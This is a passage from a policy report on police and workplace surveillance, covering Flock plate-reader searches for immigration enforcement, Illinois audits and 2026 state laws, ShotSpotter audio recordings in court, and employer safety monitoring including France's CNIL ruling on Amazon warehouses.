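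The last route requires no search. The FBI distributes national watchlists of stolen cars, missing people and suspects, and many Flock customers have their cameras check passing plates against them. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) explains that one list, "Immigration Violator", contains only entries made by ICE. Some of the plates come from administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge. If a local administrator has selected this list in a drop-down menu, the department gets an alert whenever a listed car passes. Flock says that ICE gets no alert, but the department can call ICE or stop the car.

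EFF asked agencies around the country which lists they used, and 13 had replied by June 2026. Police in Sparks, Nevada, had the immigration list switched on while their public web page named immigration enforcement as a prohibited use. Rules about search reasons would not have caught this, because nobody has to enter a reason to receive an alert.

Other vendors' networks have similar problems. Stanley notes that by 2019 ICE was using a Motorola system to find drivers. A town that switches from Flock to a competitor may need to ask the new vendor all the same questions.

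### The Illinois audit

An Illinois law in force since 2023, before the searches began, bars plate reader operators from sharing data to enforce immigration or abortion laws. Police from other states must first promise in writing not to use Illinois data for either purpose.

In May 2025 a user at a Texas sheriff's office searched cameras across the country, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female". Texas authorities were looking for a woman who had gone missing after an abortion, according to the Daily Herald's *Secretary of State*. Later reporting showed that they had also considered criminal charges against her.

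The search reached cameras in Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb. NPR Illinois (2025) reported that police there had set up their system so that other agencies could search it without making the written promise. The office of Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias also found 262 immigration-related searches of Mount Prospect's data between 14 January and 30 April, according to The Daily Illini's *Texas police illegally accessed Illinois license plate data* (2025). Giannoulias told Flock to block 46 out-of-state agencies and announced an audit.

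The audit sampled data sharing by 12 local agencies, WAND reported. In August it found that Flock had given CBP access to Illinois cameras, and Giannoulias ordered the company to end it. A sample of 12 is enough to prove that CBP had access, but too small to estimate reliably how many departments were exposed. The finding also doesn't prove that CBP used the data for deportations. CBP may have been investigating human trafficking, for example, as Illinois Times noted.

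Flock conceded that it had not built separate permissions for federal users, but it denied breaking the law. Adams (2025) pointed out in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* that the law contained no specific penalties, so the disagreement had few immediate consequences. Adams also found 14 Illinois departments that published lists of the agencies they shared data with. Those lists named 551 agencies outside the state, and the law requires a written promise from each one that is a police agency.

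Giannoulias's office soon found that CBP was also using data from Forest Park, this time through a Motorola system, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

### What the audit logs caught and missed

Researchers could find these searches because Flock's software had logged them. Without the logs, probably only two officers would have known about the Yakima County search for ICE. Logging gives the software an advantage over an officer's paper notebook or a phone call to a colleague.

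But the log only records searches, so the officer already has the car's location by the time anyone reads the entry. The number of searches also makes the entries hard to review. According to EFF, outside agencies commonly search a single city's cameras hundreds of thousands of times a month. *Chicago mayor's office responds to questions over CPD’s Flock database access* (Kwon, 2026) reported that Chicago's police alone ran more than 23,000 searches in three months. An auditor would have to check about 250 a day to keep up with those.

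Some departments had apparently never looked at their audit reports. Sedro-Woolley, a small city in Washington, told the university researchers that it had not run either audit report, so no records existed. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to release the reports on outside searches, arguing that reports they had not reviewed were not public records. If that argument succeeds, a department can keep its log secret by not reading it. Few departments publish their logs voluntarily. The ACLU of Rhode Island found only two in the state that did.

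The log also depends on what officers choose to write. About 20% of the 12 million searches EFF reviewed, or about 2.4 million, had reasons too vague for an auditor to judge the search, such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query". The true share of uninformative entries is higher by an unknown amount, because this figure leaves out reasons that are specific but false. An auditor could not tell from the entry alone that an officer who wrote "stolen vehicle" was helping ICE.

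The searches that outsiders found were mostly those where users had openly typed "ICE" or "immigration". After the publicity, anyone breaking the rules had good reason to type something else, so a fall in such entries is weak evidence that the searches have stopped.

Logs are more useful for catching officers who misuse the system for personal reasons, because the plates they search can be suspicious. In Waukegan, Illinois, officials noticed numerous searches for cars belonging to police employees and their associates. An investigation, which extended to other police databases, led to five charges of official misconduct against an officer (Miller, 2026, *Flock coverage roundup*). Detection can be slow, though. Police in nearby Warrenville only discovered in September 2026 that an officer had allegedly made unauthorised searches between late 2024 and early 2025.

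### Flock's successive fixes

In a Flock Safety statement in June 2025, Langley wrote of immigration searches that "it is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." This was a fair description of the sharing settings, but not of a pilot that many customers did not know about. Over the next 14 months, the company took on more of the responsibility.

| Date | What Flock changed | What remained possible |
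|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | It began blocking search reasons that mentioned immigration or abortion where state law forbids such searches | Officers could type "investigation" or even "hehehe" |
| August 2025 | It paused the federal pilots and took federal users out of the state and national search options | Local officers could still search for federal agents |
| By February 2026 | It made officers choose an offence from a menu | Officers could choose an acceptable offence that was not the real one |
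| August 2026 | It cut default retention to seven days, required a case code for every search and gave all customers a tool that flags unusual searches | Customers could still keep data for longer, and the codes and flags still needed checking |

Constantin (2026) reported in *Flock Safety privacy changes* that Flock's August 2026 changes followed dozens of cases of police abuse. Marlow (2026) criticised the changes one by one for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, which the ACLU of Maine republished.

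The shorter retention period is the most substantial change. It should hinder the police fairly little, since by Flock's own figures roughly 90% of searches already took place within a week of the data's collection. Marlow called it a possible step in the right direction, though the ACLU recommends 48 hours. *Flock Cameras Will Now Keep Your Car's Photos For 7 Days* (Tsui, 2026) reports that customers can still choose 30 days or more.

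The effect of the seven-day limit depends largely on a new feature called Evidence Mode, which preserves data when an officer ties a search to a case number. If the feature saves everything a search touches, rather than only the few sightings that matter to the case, officers could end up preserving large parts of the database.

The compulsory case code is harder to assess. Marlow doubted that requiring a previously optional field would help, given how easily officers had got around the earlier checks. A code that identifies a real case would be somewhat better than a word, because an auditor could compare it with the department's files, but it would add little if nobody checked it. San Diego's privacy board recommended a stronger version, in which the software blocks any search without a traceable incident number.

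Flock says departments identified more misuse after they began using its detection tool. Marlow replied that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. An independent test could plant improper searches in a sample of logs and count how many the tool flags. The tool would probably be better at detecting an officer who looks up an ex-partner 40 times than one who runs a single search for ICE.

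Flock also promised towns more control over which offences others may search their cameras for. A city could then allow searches for stolen cars and block those for immigration enforcement, but the system would still rely on the searching officer to describe the offence honestly. In November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* that ICE was still getting thousands of searches through local and state police. Flock responded that it was the only major plate reader company without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security. Even if that is true, ICE does not need a contract if a local officer will run the search.

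### The state laws of 2026

At least 23 states already regulated plate readers when Washington's legislature passed the state's first law regulating them in March 2026, according to GovTech. Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025) reported that lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced bills in 2025, but that only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted them, and that California's governor vetoed another.

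Washington's Senate Bill 6002, which the governor signed on 30 March 2026, allows police to use licence plate readers in cases involving felonies and gross misdemeanours, stolen vehicles, cars registered to people with arrest warrants, and missing or endangered people. The law bars sharing the data outside court proceedings and requires deletion after 21 days unless the police need the data as evidence, with some exceptions, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026). The law also prohibits public agencies from using the cameras for immigration enforcement.

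A closed list of permitted uses is much easier to enforce than a general purpose such as "solving crime". A search about loud music or a school place is now hard to defend in Washington, whatever reason the officer enters. OPB's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026) reports that the law took effect immediately and that Flock said it had begun applying the 21-day limit. The attorney general has until July 2027 to write model policies.

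The law also exempts the footage from public disclosure, which protects drivers from anyone who might request a record of their movements. But the University of Washington study depended on public records requests, so outsiders will still need access to the audit logs to check whether the police comply.

Oregon's law, which the governor signed a day later, lets residents sue a company that sells plate data or otherwise misuses it (Nanguneri, 2026, *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*). Illinois had no comparable right to sue when Giannoulias found that CBP had accessed the state's data. The right is less useful against a police officer in another state who gives a false reason for a search.

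Colorado legislators tried to require a warrant before officials could look up a car's past locations. A warrant, unlike an audit log, requires a judge to approve the search beforehand. The sponsors dropped the bill for the year in April 2026, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which had supported it. Members of Congress have proposed both tighter rules and an outright ban.

### How strong is the case for the network?

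Police officers who use Flock often call it invaluable, as Johnson and Hempel-Edgers (2026) found around Chicago in *Police say Flock is invaluable*. Their best argument for it is the same national reach that worries critics, because suspects drive across city and state lines, and a department that can search only its own cameras loses track of them at its boundary. After the Brown University shooting in Rhode Island, plate readers helped police find the suspect's body at a storage facility in New Hampshire. A strict ban on sharing could make such searches slower or impossible.

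Defenders also argue that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy. Ridgeland's former police chief compared a plate reader to an officer writing down plates at the roadside. The comparison works for one camera, but less well for a department that can search more than 20,000 of them and reconstruct weeks of a person's movements.

The logs partly support the police on the scale of the problem. EFF found hundreds of protest-related searches among 12 million, or fewer than one in 12,000. Even allowing for vague and false reasons in the logs, most searches probably concern ordinary crime. But with so many searches, even a small share can affect many people, and a single search can lead an immigration officer to someone's home.

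The evidence on crimes solved is weaker than the anecdotes suggest. Seets reports Flock's estimate that its cameras helped with more than a million investigations in 2025. That figure comes from the company selling the cameras, and it has the same weakness as San Diego's count of assisted cases. The University of Washington researchers describe the readers' effectiveness as disputed, citing three outside studies along with an analysis by Flock representatives that found the systems very effective. The readers very likely help to recover stolen cars, but how many other crimes they solve is uncertain.

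### Towns that left

According to Michigan Public, at least 30 localities switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled their contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026, including Flagstaff, Arizona; Santa Cruz, California; Eugene, Oregon; and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Auburn and Ithaca in New York later voted to leave the network (*Flock cameras in the Finger Lakes*, 2026), and San Diego followed in November. In December, Saline County in Illinois suspended its use of the system after prosecutors charged a former deputy with misusing it (Ritter and Parker, *Saline County Sheriff's Office suspends use of Flock system after deputy charged*, 2026). Flock said in early 2026 that far more agencies were joining than leaving.

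Flagstaff first tried to keep its 36 cameras under tighter rules. The police left the state and national networks, shared data with only two local agencies and cut retention from 30 days to 14. These changes closed most of the routes by which data could reach ICE. The mayor had hoped they would be enough but concluded that residents no longer trusted Flock, and the council ended the contract. Santa Cruz learned that its data had gone into the national network without city officials' knowledge, although California law forbids sharing with agencies in other states. Its council voted to leave Flock in January 2026.

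Langley made that trust harder to repair when he sent customers an email describing the opposition as a "coordinated attack" by activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness". The police chief in Staunton, Virginia, replied that the people raising concerns there were local citizens and that their questions were "democracy in action". A few days later, the city announced that it was ending its contract.

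After Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its contract with Flock, the company reinstalled cameras there, and the city covered them up. Even if a town removes all its cameras, those in neighbouring towns can still record its residents when they drive to work.

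## Gunshot detectors and the recording of voices

Flock also sells street microphones that detect gunshots. The largest vendor is SoundThinking, whose system is called ShotSpotter. The microphones' stated purpose, which is narrower than a plate reader's, is to tell police that someone has fired a gun, and where, even if nobody calls. But they have to run all the time to catch a gunshot, so they also pick up people shouting nearby. Prosecutors have offered recordings of such voices as evidence in at least two murder cases.

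### How the microphones locate a shot

ShotSpotter's sensors sit on buildings and lamp posts, usually 20 to 30 feet above the street, with microphones about as good as a smartphone's. Ralph Clark, the company's chief executive, told the ACLU that it installs 15 to 20 of them per square mile, which puts them very roughly 400 metres apart. Software detects "impulsive" sounds, meaning loud ones that start and end suddenly. When a sensor picks one up, it sends the exact time to a central server. If the times from three or more sensors fit a single source, the server calculates its location.

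It does so by comparing arrival times. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so it reaches distant sensors later. The server doesn't know when the gun went off, so one arrival time tells it nothing about distance. Two arrival times, however, show how much further the gun was from one sensor than from the other:

Distance to B − distance to A = 340 × (arrival time at B − arrival time at A)

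Suppose sensor B is 510 metres east of sensor A, and sensor C is 420 metres north of A. The bang reaches B 0.50 seconds after A, and C about 0.41 seconds after A. The gun is therefore 170 metres further from B than from A, and 140 metres further from C than from A. Each difference fits a curve of possible locations. The two curves cross at only one point, 160 metres east and 120 metres north of A.

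A timing error of a hundredth of a second changes the calculated difference between two sensors' distances from a gunshot by only 3.4 metres. An echo can cause a larger error because the sound has taken a longer route. According to EFF's *Gunshot Detection*, a ShotSpotter analyst testified in a 2017 case that the sensors had placed a shooting a block away from where it happened.

Software called a classifier then labels the noise as gunfire, fireworks, a helicopter and so on, and discards some of the obvious false alarms. For the rest, a human reviewer looks at the waveforms and listens to a short clip from each nearby sensor. If the reviewer decides the noise was gunfire, the police receive the location and one clip, typically within a minute of the shot. In AP's *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech*, the company defends the reviewers as a positive check on the algorithm.

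The system therefore stores audio that could contain speech in two places. The company keeps the clips indefinitely. Each sensor also holds a rolling recording of everything it has picked up over the past day or more, so that staff can look for a shot the system missed.

### Voices in court

In Oakland, California, a gunshot sensor recorded the last words of Tyrone Lyles, who asked someone he called "R" why he had done it. The court allowed the recording as evidence, and prosecutors used it to help convict Arliton Johnson of murder, according to *Gunfire Game Changer or Big Brother's Hidden Ears?* (Gecas, 2016).

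A Massachusetts court decided the opposite. In December 2011, sensors in New Bedford recorded part of a street argument in which two men, Jonathan Flores and Jason Denison, fired at each other. A stray bullet killed Michael Pina, who was 20. Denison at first denied being involved, but someone on the recording shouts "No, Jason! No, Jason!" Police also used the recording to work out the order of events, and it matched what witnesses had told them.

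Few cases make a stronger argument for using captured speech. A young man was dead, a suspect had lied, and the recording helped show what happened. Prosecutors added that people who yell at each other in a public street cannot expect privacy.

In 2015 the judge accepted the point about privacy, since a crowd of neighbours had also heard the quarrel, but still excluded the recording. *Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigations and Actions* (Hedges, 2017) summarises the reasoning. The Massachusetts wiretap law prohibits secretly recording what people say, even when passers-by can overhear, and Denison didn't know about the microphones. The judge also found the interception wilful, because the police had "purposefully directed the placement of the sensors", and described the system as "continuous secret audio surveillance of selective urban neighborhoods".

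The two rulings come from different states, and the Massachusetts one came from a trial court. The state's highest court considered ShotSpotter evidence in another case, *Commonwealth v. Rios*, in 2025, but *When Technology Testifies* (Mazzone, 2025) says that dispute was about the defence lawyer's performance and newly discovered evidence, not recorded speech. In much of the United States, whether such a recording is admissible probably depends on the wording of the state's eavesdropping law.

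The company has long said that voices do not trigger its sensors. That seems to be true, but as Privacy SOS pointed out about the New Bedford case, a recording triggered by a loud bang also picks up voices. The company has acknowledged three such recordings among three million detected incidents over a decade, a very small share even if it has missed some. But people tend to shout just before and after a shooting, which is when a detective would most like to know what they said.

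### The privacy audit

In early 2019 the Toronto police decided not to buy ShotSpotter after residents raised privacy and other concerns. The company then hired the Policing Project, a non-profit group at New York University's law school, to review how ShotSpotter handled audio. The Policing Project read contracts and training materials, interviewed staff and watched the clip reviewers at work. Its *Privacy Audit & Assessment of ShotSpotter, Inc.’s Gunshot Detection Technology* (2020) concluded that the risk of voice surveillance was "extremely low in practice".

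The auditors were not entirely independent. The company paid for the work and had funded the Policing Project since 2018, and its chief executive sat on the group's advisory board. The Policing Project disclosed all this and controlled the text. Its factual findings are still specific enough to be useful, and some are unflattering. For example, police departments controlled the review and downloading of audio until 2012, when the company changed its business model and took over. The auditors considered the company's control essential to their conclusion, because an officer can no longer search a sensor's recordings for a conversation.

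They made 11 recommendations. The main ones were:

| Subject | What the auditors recommended | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Audio held on each sensor | Cut it from 72 hours to 30 | Updated the software on all its sensors |
| Clips of shots first missed by the system | Cut them from up to 2 seconds before and 4 after the shot to 1 second each side | Automated the new limit |
| Requests for extra audio | Refuse them and fight subpoenas | Adopted this as a written policy |
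| Sensor locations | Do not tell the police exactly where they are | Adopted this as a written policy |
| Staff access | Restrict it, log every download and have a supervisor approve any over a minute | Removed access from several posts, including executives, and agreed to the other controls |
| Clinics, schools, places of worship and public housing | Avoid them where possible | Promised only "reasonable efforts" |

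The 30-hour limit is a good example of how to set a retention period. The company was handling three or four requests a day about missed or wrongly located shots, and police made most of them within 30 hours. Older audio was therefore of little use for the stated purpose, but detectives might still have wanted it. Deleting it is also a stronger protection than promising to fight subpoenas, because a judge can overrule the company.

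SoundThinking's *Overview of Community Privacy Protections* (2026) says the company adopted all 11 recommendations. The ABA Journal reported an exception for the recommendation on sensitive locations, which seems the fairer description. The company argued that it could not avoid public housing altogether without leaving gaps in places where shootings are common.

The overview also states that no clip contains personally identifiable information, but it says a voice can be heard if it is loud enough and coincides with the gunfire. These claims are hard to reconcile, because one second is long enough to shout someone's name, as in "No, Jason!"

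The audit did not cover the accuracy of alerts, which matters for anyone the police meet when they respond to one. According to EFF, Chicago's inspector general found that fewer than 10% of ShotSpotter alerts led to evidence of a gun crime. Some of the others may have been real shots that left no trace. The inspector general also found that officers had stopped and frisked people partly because of the overall number of alerts in an area. Police were using a tool for finding gunfire as a reason to search people, though this did not involve recording anyone's voice.

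The audit also describes the system as it was in 2019. The NYPD (2026) still cites the audit's "extremely low" finding in its official ShotSpotter policy. Clark had once offered to let the ACLU inspect the source code in confidence. The ACLU declined, partly because it lacked the staff and partly because the company could replace the code at any time through an upgrade.

### From gunshots to screams

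In October 2025, EFF warned that Flock was preparing to add a feature called "Distress Detection" to its gunshot detectors, formerly called Raven and now Audio Detection. The feature would pick out the sounds of people in distress. The first advertisements mentioned "screaming", but Flock quietly changed the word to "distress" after EFF objected, according to a later EFF post that Techdirt republished.

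The new wording made the purpose vaguer. A city can test whether a detector responds to screams, but "distress" could include crying, pleading or a heated argument. In its account, EFF does not suggest that the software changed when the advertisement did.

EFF argued that the feature would violate several states' eavesdropping laws. The Denison ruling makes this plausible, because the judge found an illegal interception even though the microphones had recorded speech by accident while detecting gunfire. A distress detector is meant to pick up human voices, so a vendor could hardly call the recording accidental. Flock might have replied that a scream has no words and therefore isn't a communication. That argument could work if the device sent only an alert and discarded the sound. It would be much less convincing if the device also sent police a clip, because people being attacked often scream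 words.

Detecting screams would also have made the technical protections harder to keep. SoundThinking says that voices cannot trigger ShotSpotter because they are not sudden enough and are too quiet to reach three sensors. A scream detector cannot depend on sounds being that sudden or reaching three sensors. It would probably have to accept sounds that reach only one or two, which would make the location less certain, or the vendor would have to install many more sensors.

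There is a reasonable case for such a detector, because someone who is being attacked may be unable to reach a phone, and neighbours often assume that somebody else has called. Police make the same argument for gunshot detection, which can let them send help to a shooting that nobody reports. Clark told people worried about street microphones that their mobile phones have better ones and go everywhere with them. He was probably right about the phones, but people can choose to leave their phones at home.

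The argument is weaker for screams than for gunshots because screams are much more common and usually harmless, like those of children in playgrounds or fans at football matches. As with the drowsiness detector, most alarms could be false even if the error rate is low, and each false alarm might send armed officers to a noisy party. EFF notes that a gunshot alert in Chicago ended with police shooting at children lighting fireworks.

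Flock eventually dropped the feature, saying it did so "after careful consideration and community consultation". EFF's post names no city where the feature had gone into use, so this is a case of function creep that a vendor advertised and then abandoned, with no record of harm. Flock still sells the microphones and already markets them for detecting more than gunfire, including "community disruption" such as fireworks and car stunts. Since the feature was to run on the gunshot detectors, Flock could presumably bring it back with another update.

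### Terms that would force a new decision

Cities that vote on gunshot detection equipment also need to vote on what its software detects. SoundThinking says that Oakland approved ShotSpotter unanimously in November 2019 under one of the country's strictest surveillance laws, and that a San Francisco privacy board approved it a year later. Such a vote restrains the vendor more when the city describes precisely what it is approving.

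The most useful term would be a closed list of the sounds a detector may identify, like the list of permitted uses in Washington's plate reader law. If the approval covers only gunfire, adding screams or fireworks requires another vote. San Diego's surveillance ordinance already requires a new vote for a new purpose or manner of use, but this depends on somebody noticing the change.

The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce any update that adds a sound to the detector's list, and to keep the new feature off until the council has voted. The same should apply to changes in the number of sensors needed for an alert, the length of the clips and the hours of audio each sensor holds. These settings keep most speech from reaching the police, and a vendor could loosen them without changing the list of sounds.

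A city also needs a way to check what the system does. The ACLU suggested that cities pay an outside firm to monitor it. A simpler test would be to play recordings of speech and screams near a sample of sensors after each update and see whether the system produces a clip. This would catch a feature like Distress Detection fairly cheaply, though it would not reveal everything the software can do.

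Without such terms, residents depend mostly on the vendor. SoundThinking says its "culture of privacy protection" takes care of new features. That may be true under the present management, but the ACLU worried that these assurances could disappear under a later chief executive, once people were used to the microphones. Publishing changes helps only somewhat. The New York police list the revisions to their ShotSpotter policy, including those on its capabilities and data retention, but this does not give residents a vote on them.

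Oversight rules need to cover free trials too, because in many places police can run them without approval from anyone outside the department. Police in Fall River, Massachusetts, decided not to pay ShotSpotter's $90,000 annual fee, then kept using the system when the company offered it for free. San Francisco voters approved a measure that, according to EFF, lets police use new surveillance technology for a year without oversight. Under a rule like that, police could run a scream detector for months before any elected official had to consider it.

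## Hazard-detecting cameras and wearables in factories, warehouses and building sites

Employers use cameras and wearable sensors to detect dangerous lifting, missing helmets, near-misses with forklifts and exhaustion. An employer can often install these systems, and later change what they report, on its own authority, whereas a city that wants gunshot detectors may have to hold a vote. Workers also depend on the employer for their wages, so objecting is risky.

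### How the products work

Some of the camera software, such as Intenseye, runs on CCTV that a site already has. Intenseye looks for hazards, awkward postures and breaches of safety rules. *Monitoring Employees' Workplace Performance through AI Workplace Health, Safety and Wellbeing Tools*, by Ballot Jones for the University of Melbourne, reviews Intenseye and seven other products using public sources such as the vendors' websites.

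Software that checks lifting relies on pose estimation. A neural network marks the positions of a worker's joints in each video frame, and the software connects them into a stick figure and measures its angles. Suppose it places the shoulders 40 centimetres above the hips and 30 centimetres in front of them:

Angle of the back from vertical = arctan(30 / 40) ≈ 37°

If the site's limit is 30 degrees, the software records a bad lift when a worker bends further than that. It may miss a bad lift if the worker bends towards the camera, because a flat image shows little of that movement. Intenseye advertises that it can detect movements as small as a change in the angle of a wrist.

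Helmet and vest detection is simpler. The software draws a box around each person and checks for a helmet on the head and a bright vest on the torso. It has to check their position, or a worker carrying a helmet under one arm would pass.

Camera software measures the distance between a worker and a forklift by working out where each is on the floor. An installer marks several points in the camera's view whose real positions are known, and the software uses them to convert the image into a floor plan. It then estimates where the worker's feet and the forklift's wheels touch the ground. If they are 1.8 metres apart and the limit is 3 metres, it raises an alert or logs a near-miss. Other systems use radio tags on workers and vehicles, which can detect them around corners too.

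Wearables can track a worker's movements across the site. WakeCap fits a sensor to the back of a construction helmet and collects data on the wearer's location and activity. Wenco's SmartCap uses a headband that measures the brain's electrical activity to estimate fatigue, and also records location. The ReadiWatch, from the Canadian company Fatigue Science, alerts its wearer when an estimated fatigue score crosses a limit.

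Fatigue Science also sells software called Readi that needs no wearable. It predicts fatigue from a worker's shift schedule, basic personal details and sometimes a sleep survey. Its model grew out of US Army research and records of more than five million anonymised sleeps. The company says this will "keep unions happy". But Ballot Jones points out that a law restricting only the collection of biometric data could fail to cover software that infers almost as much without it.

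### From a hazard to a named worker

Many of these alerts work without identifying anyone. If someone walks into a loading bay without a helmet, a loudspeaker can play a reminder to put one on. But most systems hold enough information to identify the person, and employers can use the same records to assess performance.

| System | Safety output | What can link it to a name | What else the data can show |
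|---|---|---|---|
| Posture camera | A dangerous lift | Face, or workstation and rota | Lifts per hour |
| Helmet and vest camera | Missing equipment | Face, or a supervisor who views the clip | Who was present, and when |
| Forklift distance camera | A near-miss | The driver's login to the truck | Trips per shift, time spent parked |
| Location wearable | A worker in a danger zone | The register of who received which device | Break length, time away from the work area, who met whom |
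| Fatigue wearable | Low alertness | The same register | Alertness by hour, and possibly sleep habits |

Location data are especially easy to reuse for performance monitoring. Suppose a helmet reports its position every ten seconds. If it leaves the worker's bench after the 10:02:10 reading and is next there at 10:19:40, the worker was away for about 17 and a half minutes. If breaks are 15 minutes long, a manager can list everyone who overran with one database query, without any new sensor or model. The query won't show whether there was a queue for the toilets or a supervisor stopped the worker to chat.

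WakeCap openly sells this kind of use. Its main purpose is to monitor workforce activity, and it advertises "profit-impacting" data. Wenco, by contrast, promotes SmartCap as a way to prevent fatigue incidents. Ballot Jones reasons that if WakeCap can produce such data, SmartCap probably can too. That seems right for location data, which both collect, but it doesn't show that any SmartCap customer has used the data this way.

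Installing safety software on existing cameras often changes their purpose, because the site may have bought them to prevent theft. In its data processing policy, Intenseye tells customers that they may need to add "ensuring occupational health and safety", or other wording they consider appropriate, to the stated purposes of their cameras. Ballot Jones sees this as using safety to justify broader surveillance. A kinder reading is that Intenseye is reminding customers to tell staff about the new use. Intenseye also keeps data from situations it classes as faulty or hazardous to train its models, so the vendor as well as the employer can benefit from data on workers' mistakes.

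### How much repurposing is documented?

The published evidence mostly shows that employers could repurpose these systems. It contains much less about employers who did.

For *Digital Surveillance* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public policy for Congress, interviewed 11 organisations and reviewed 122 studies. Seven of the organisations said employers could misuse monitoring tools by using them for unintended purposes. Representatives of the security industry's trade associations added that most of the tools were designed for safety and security, and could therefore measure productivity badly. This admission is useful because it comes from an industry that sells the tools, but it is a warning about what might happen and doesn't name any employer.

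In May 2025, a parliamentary committee in the Australian state of Victoria described employers covertly using safety surveillance for purposes such as performance management, and called this unfair and distressing (*Inquiry into workplace surveillance*, Finding 4). The finding itself does not identify any workplace. Ballot Jones, who supports the committee's concern, notes that the committee discussed the tools at risk in very general terms and referred to some that had apparently never reached the market.

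The committee also heard mostly from one side. According to the Victorian Government's *Workplace Surveillance*, it received over 40 submissions and heard from 38 stakeholders. Industry groups took part, but only one of the large employers it invited made its own submission, and none came to a hearing. Their absence weakens their grounds for objecting to the committee's conclusions, but it also left the committee with less evidence to check the unions' accounts against.

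*Surveillance Creep* (Farthing, Sacher and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of Technology Sydney, discusses function creep under the name "purpose creep". Its plausible but hypothetical example is a camera that protects staff from abusive customers and might later record behaviour the employer dislikes.

The same report does name some employers. The supermarket chain Woolworths gave warehouse workers headsets that told them which items to pick, and scored each worker daily against a target rate. Workers who scored below 100% risked discipline, and anger about the system contributed to a strike by more than 1,500 people in November 2024. Safetrac, a compliance training company, reportedly used the laptops of staff working at home to record sound for up to ten hours a day. Both cases are troubling, but neither began as a safety system, and Woolworths designed its programme from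 the start to speed up work.

Another review, *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), covers cases in which monitoring exceeded its "stated purposes or created significant privacy risks". These are separate problems, because a system can be intrusive for years without its purpose changing.

The shortage of named cases is weak evidence that repurposing is rare. In a 2026 Australian poll that Farthing and colleagues cite, only 9% of respondents knew of monitoring in their own workplace. A worker warned about long breaks may never learn that the data came from a safety helmet. US agencies that handle complaints about discrimination, union rights and workplace safety told GAO that they do not track which complaints involve digital surveillance. Finding out what an employer does with its data usually requires an on-site investigation.

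### Inside Amazon's French warehouses

In November 2019, after press reports about Amazon's practices, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, inspected the offices of Amazon France Logistique and two of its warehouses, at Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar. The two warehouses had 2,714 employees and over 3,000 temporary workers between them. The resulting decision is unusual because the CNIL examined individual measurements and asked whether Amazon needed each one.

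The system used handheld barcode scanners, not cameras or AI models that detect hazards. Workers scanned items as they received, stored, picked and packed them. From the scans, Amazon calculated 43 quality indicators, along with measures of productivity and inactivity, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. It used them to manage orders in real time, plan work, assess staff each week and decide who needed training.

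Amazon defended some of the measurements partly on safety grounds. The dispute centred on three indicators and on how long the company kept its data:

| What Amazon recorded | Amazon's reason | CNIL, December 2023 | Council of State, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun": an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last one during storage | Rushing causes stock errors and safety risks | Unlawful | Lawful |
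| "Idle time": no scan for ten minutes or more | It may reveal a technical fault, a worker who needs help or an unauthorised break | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Latency": a gap of one to ten minutes around breaks and the start or end of a shift | Supervisors cannot check in person whether thousands of people are at their stations | Unlawful | Lawful |
| All indicators kept for 31 days | Reassigning, training and evaluating workers | Excessive | Excessive |

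The safety argument was strongest for the first indicator, since someone who stores an item in under 1.25 seconds has probably skipped a step. Amazon also said the indicator helped to ensure "proper postures", according to an AFP report in SecurityWeek. That claim is weak, because a scanner records when someone pulled the trigger, and a worker can bend badly at any speed.

If a worker had too much idle time, or if weekly performance fell by more than 10%, Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to discuss whether the worker needed retraining. Wolters Kluwer reports that disciplinary sanctions followed such letters. Amazon said the idle-time indicator could reveal three situations, but only one of them, an unauthorised break, was clearly the worker's fault, and Amazon could not tell it from a broken scanner by the number alone.

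The CNIL accepted that Amazon needed scanners and precise monitoring to ensure quality and safety (*Employee monitoring*, 2024). But it found that the speed indicator tracked workers to the nearest second, and that the idle-time and latency indicators could force them to justify even very short pauses. It also found that supervisors already had plenty of live data for spotting problems, and that weekly totals for each worker would have been enough for training and weekly assessments. It fined the company €32 million.

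Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which cut the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* quotes the ruling at length. The judges found that the speed indicator was meant to catch mistakes, did not require anyone to work at a particular pace, and applied to only one of the four main tasks. The idle-time alert appeared only after ten minutes without a scan, and the latency indicator covered only short periods around scheduled breaks.

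The CNIL considered what it is like to work under a device that times everything, while the court asked when each alert appeared and what it was for. The CNIL's approach better captures the worker's experience, because although each alert looks fairly narrow in isolation, a worker experiences all of them together for a whole shift.

They agreed on retention. Amazon had not shown why it needed every indicator for 31 days, and the court described the breach as serious negligence. An alert after ten idle minutes can help a supervisor fix a jammed conveyor, but a month of those alerts is a record of when somebody stopped working. Of the five choices that make up a system's objective, the judges allowed Amazon's choice of what to detect but objected to how long it kept the results.

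Amazon had told the CNIL that it would stop processing the speed indicator, raise the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes and cut retention to seven days. The first two promises now go beyond what the court required. Amazon did not contest several other breaches. Until April 2020, it had not properly informed temporary workers about the data collection. Several people had also shared one account with a weak password for the video surveillance software, so an audit log could not show which of them had watched the footage.

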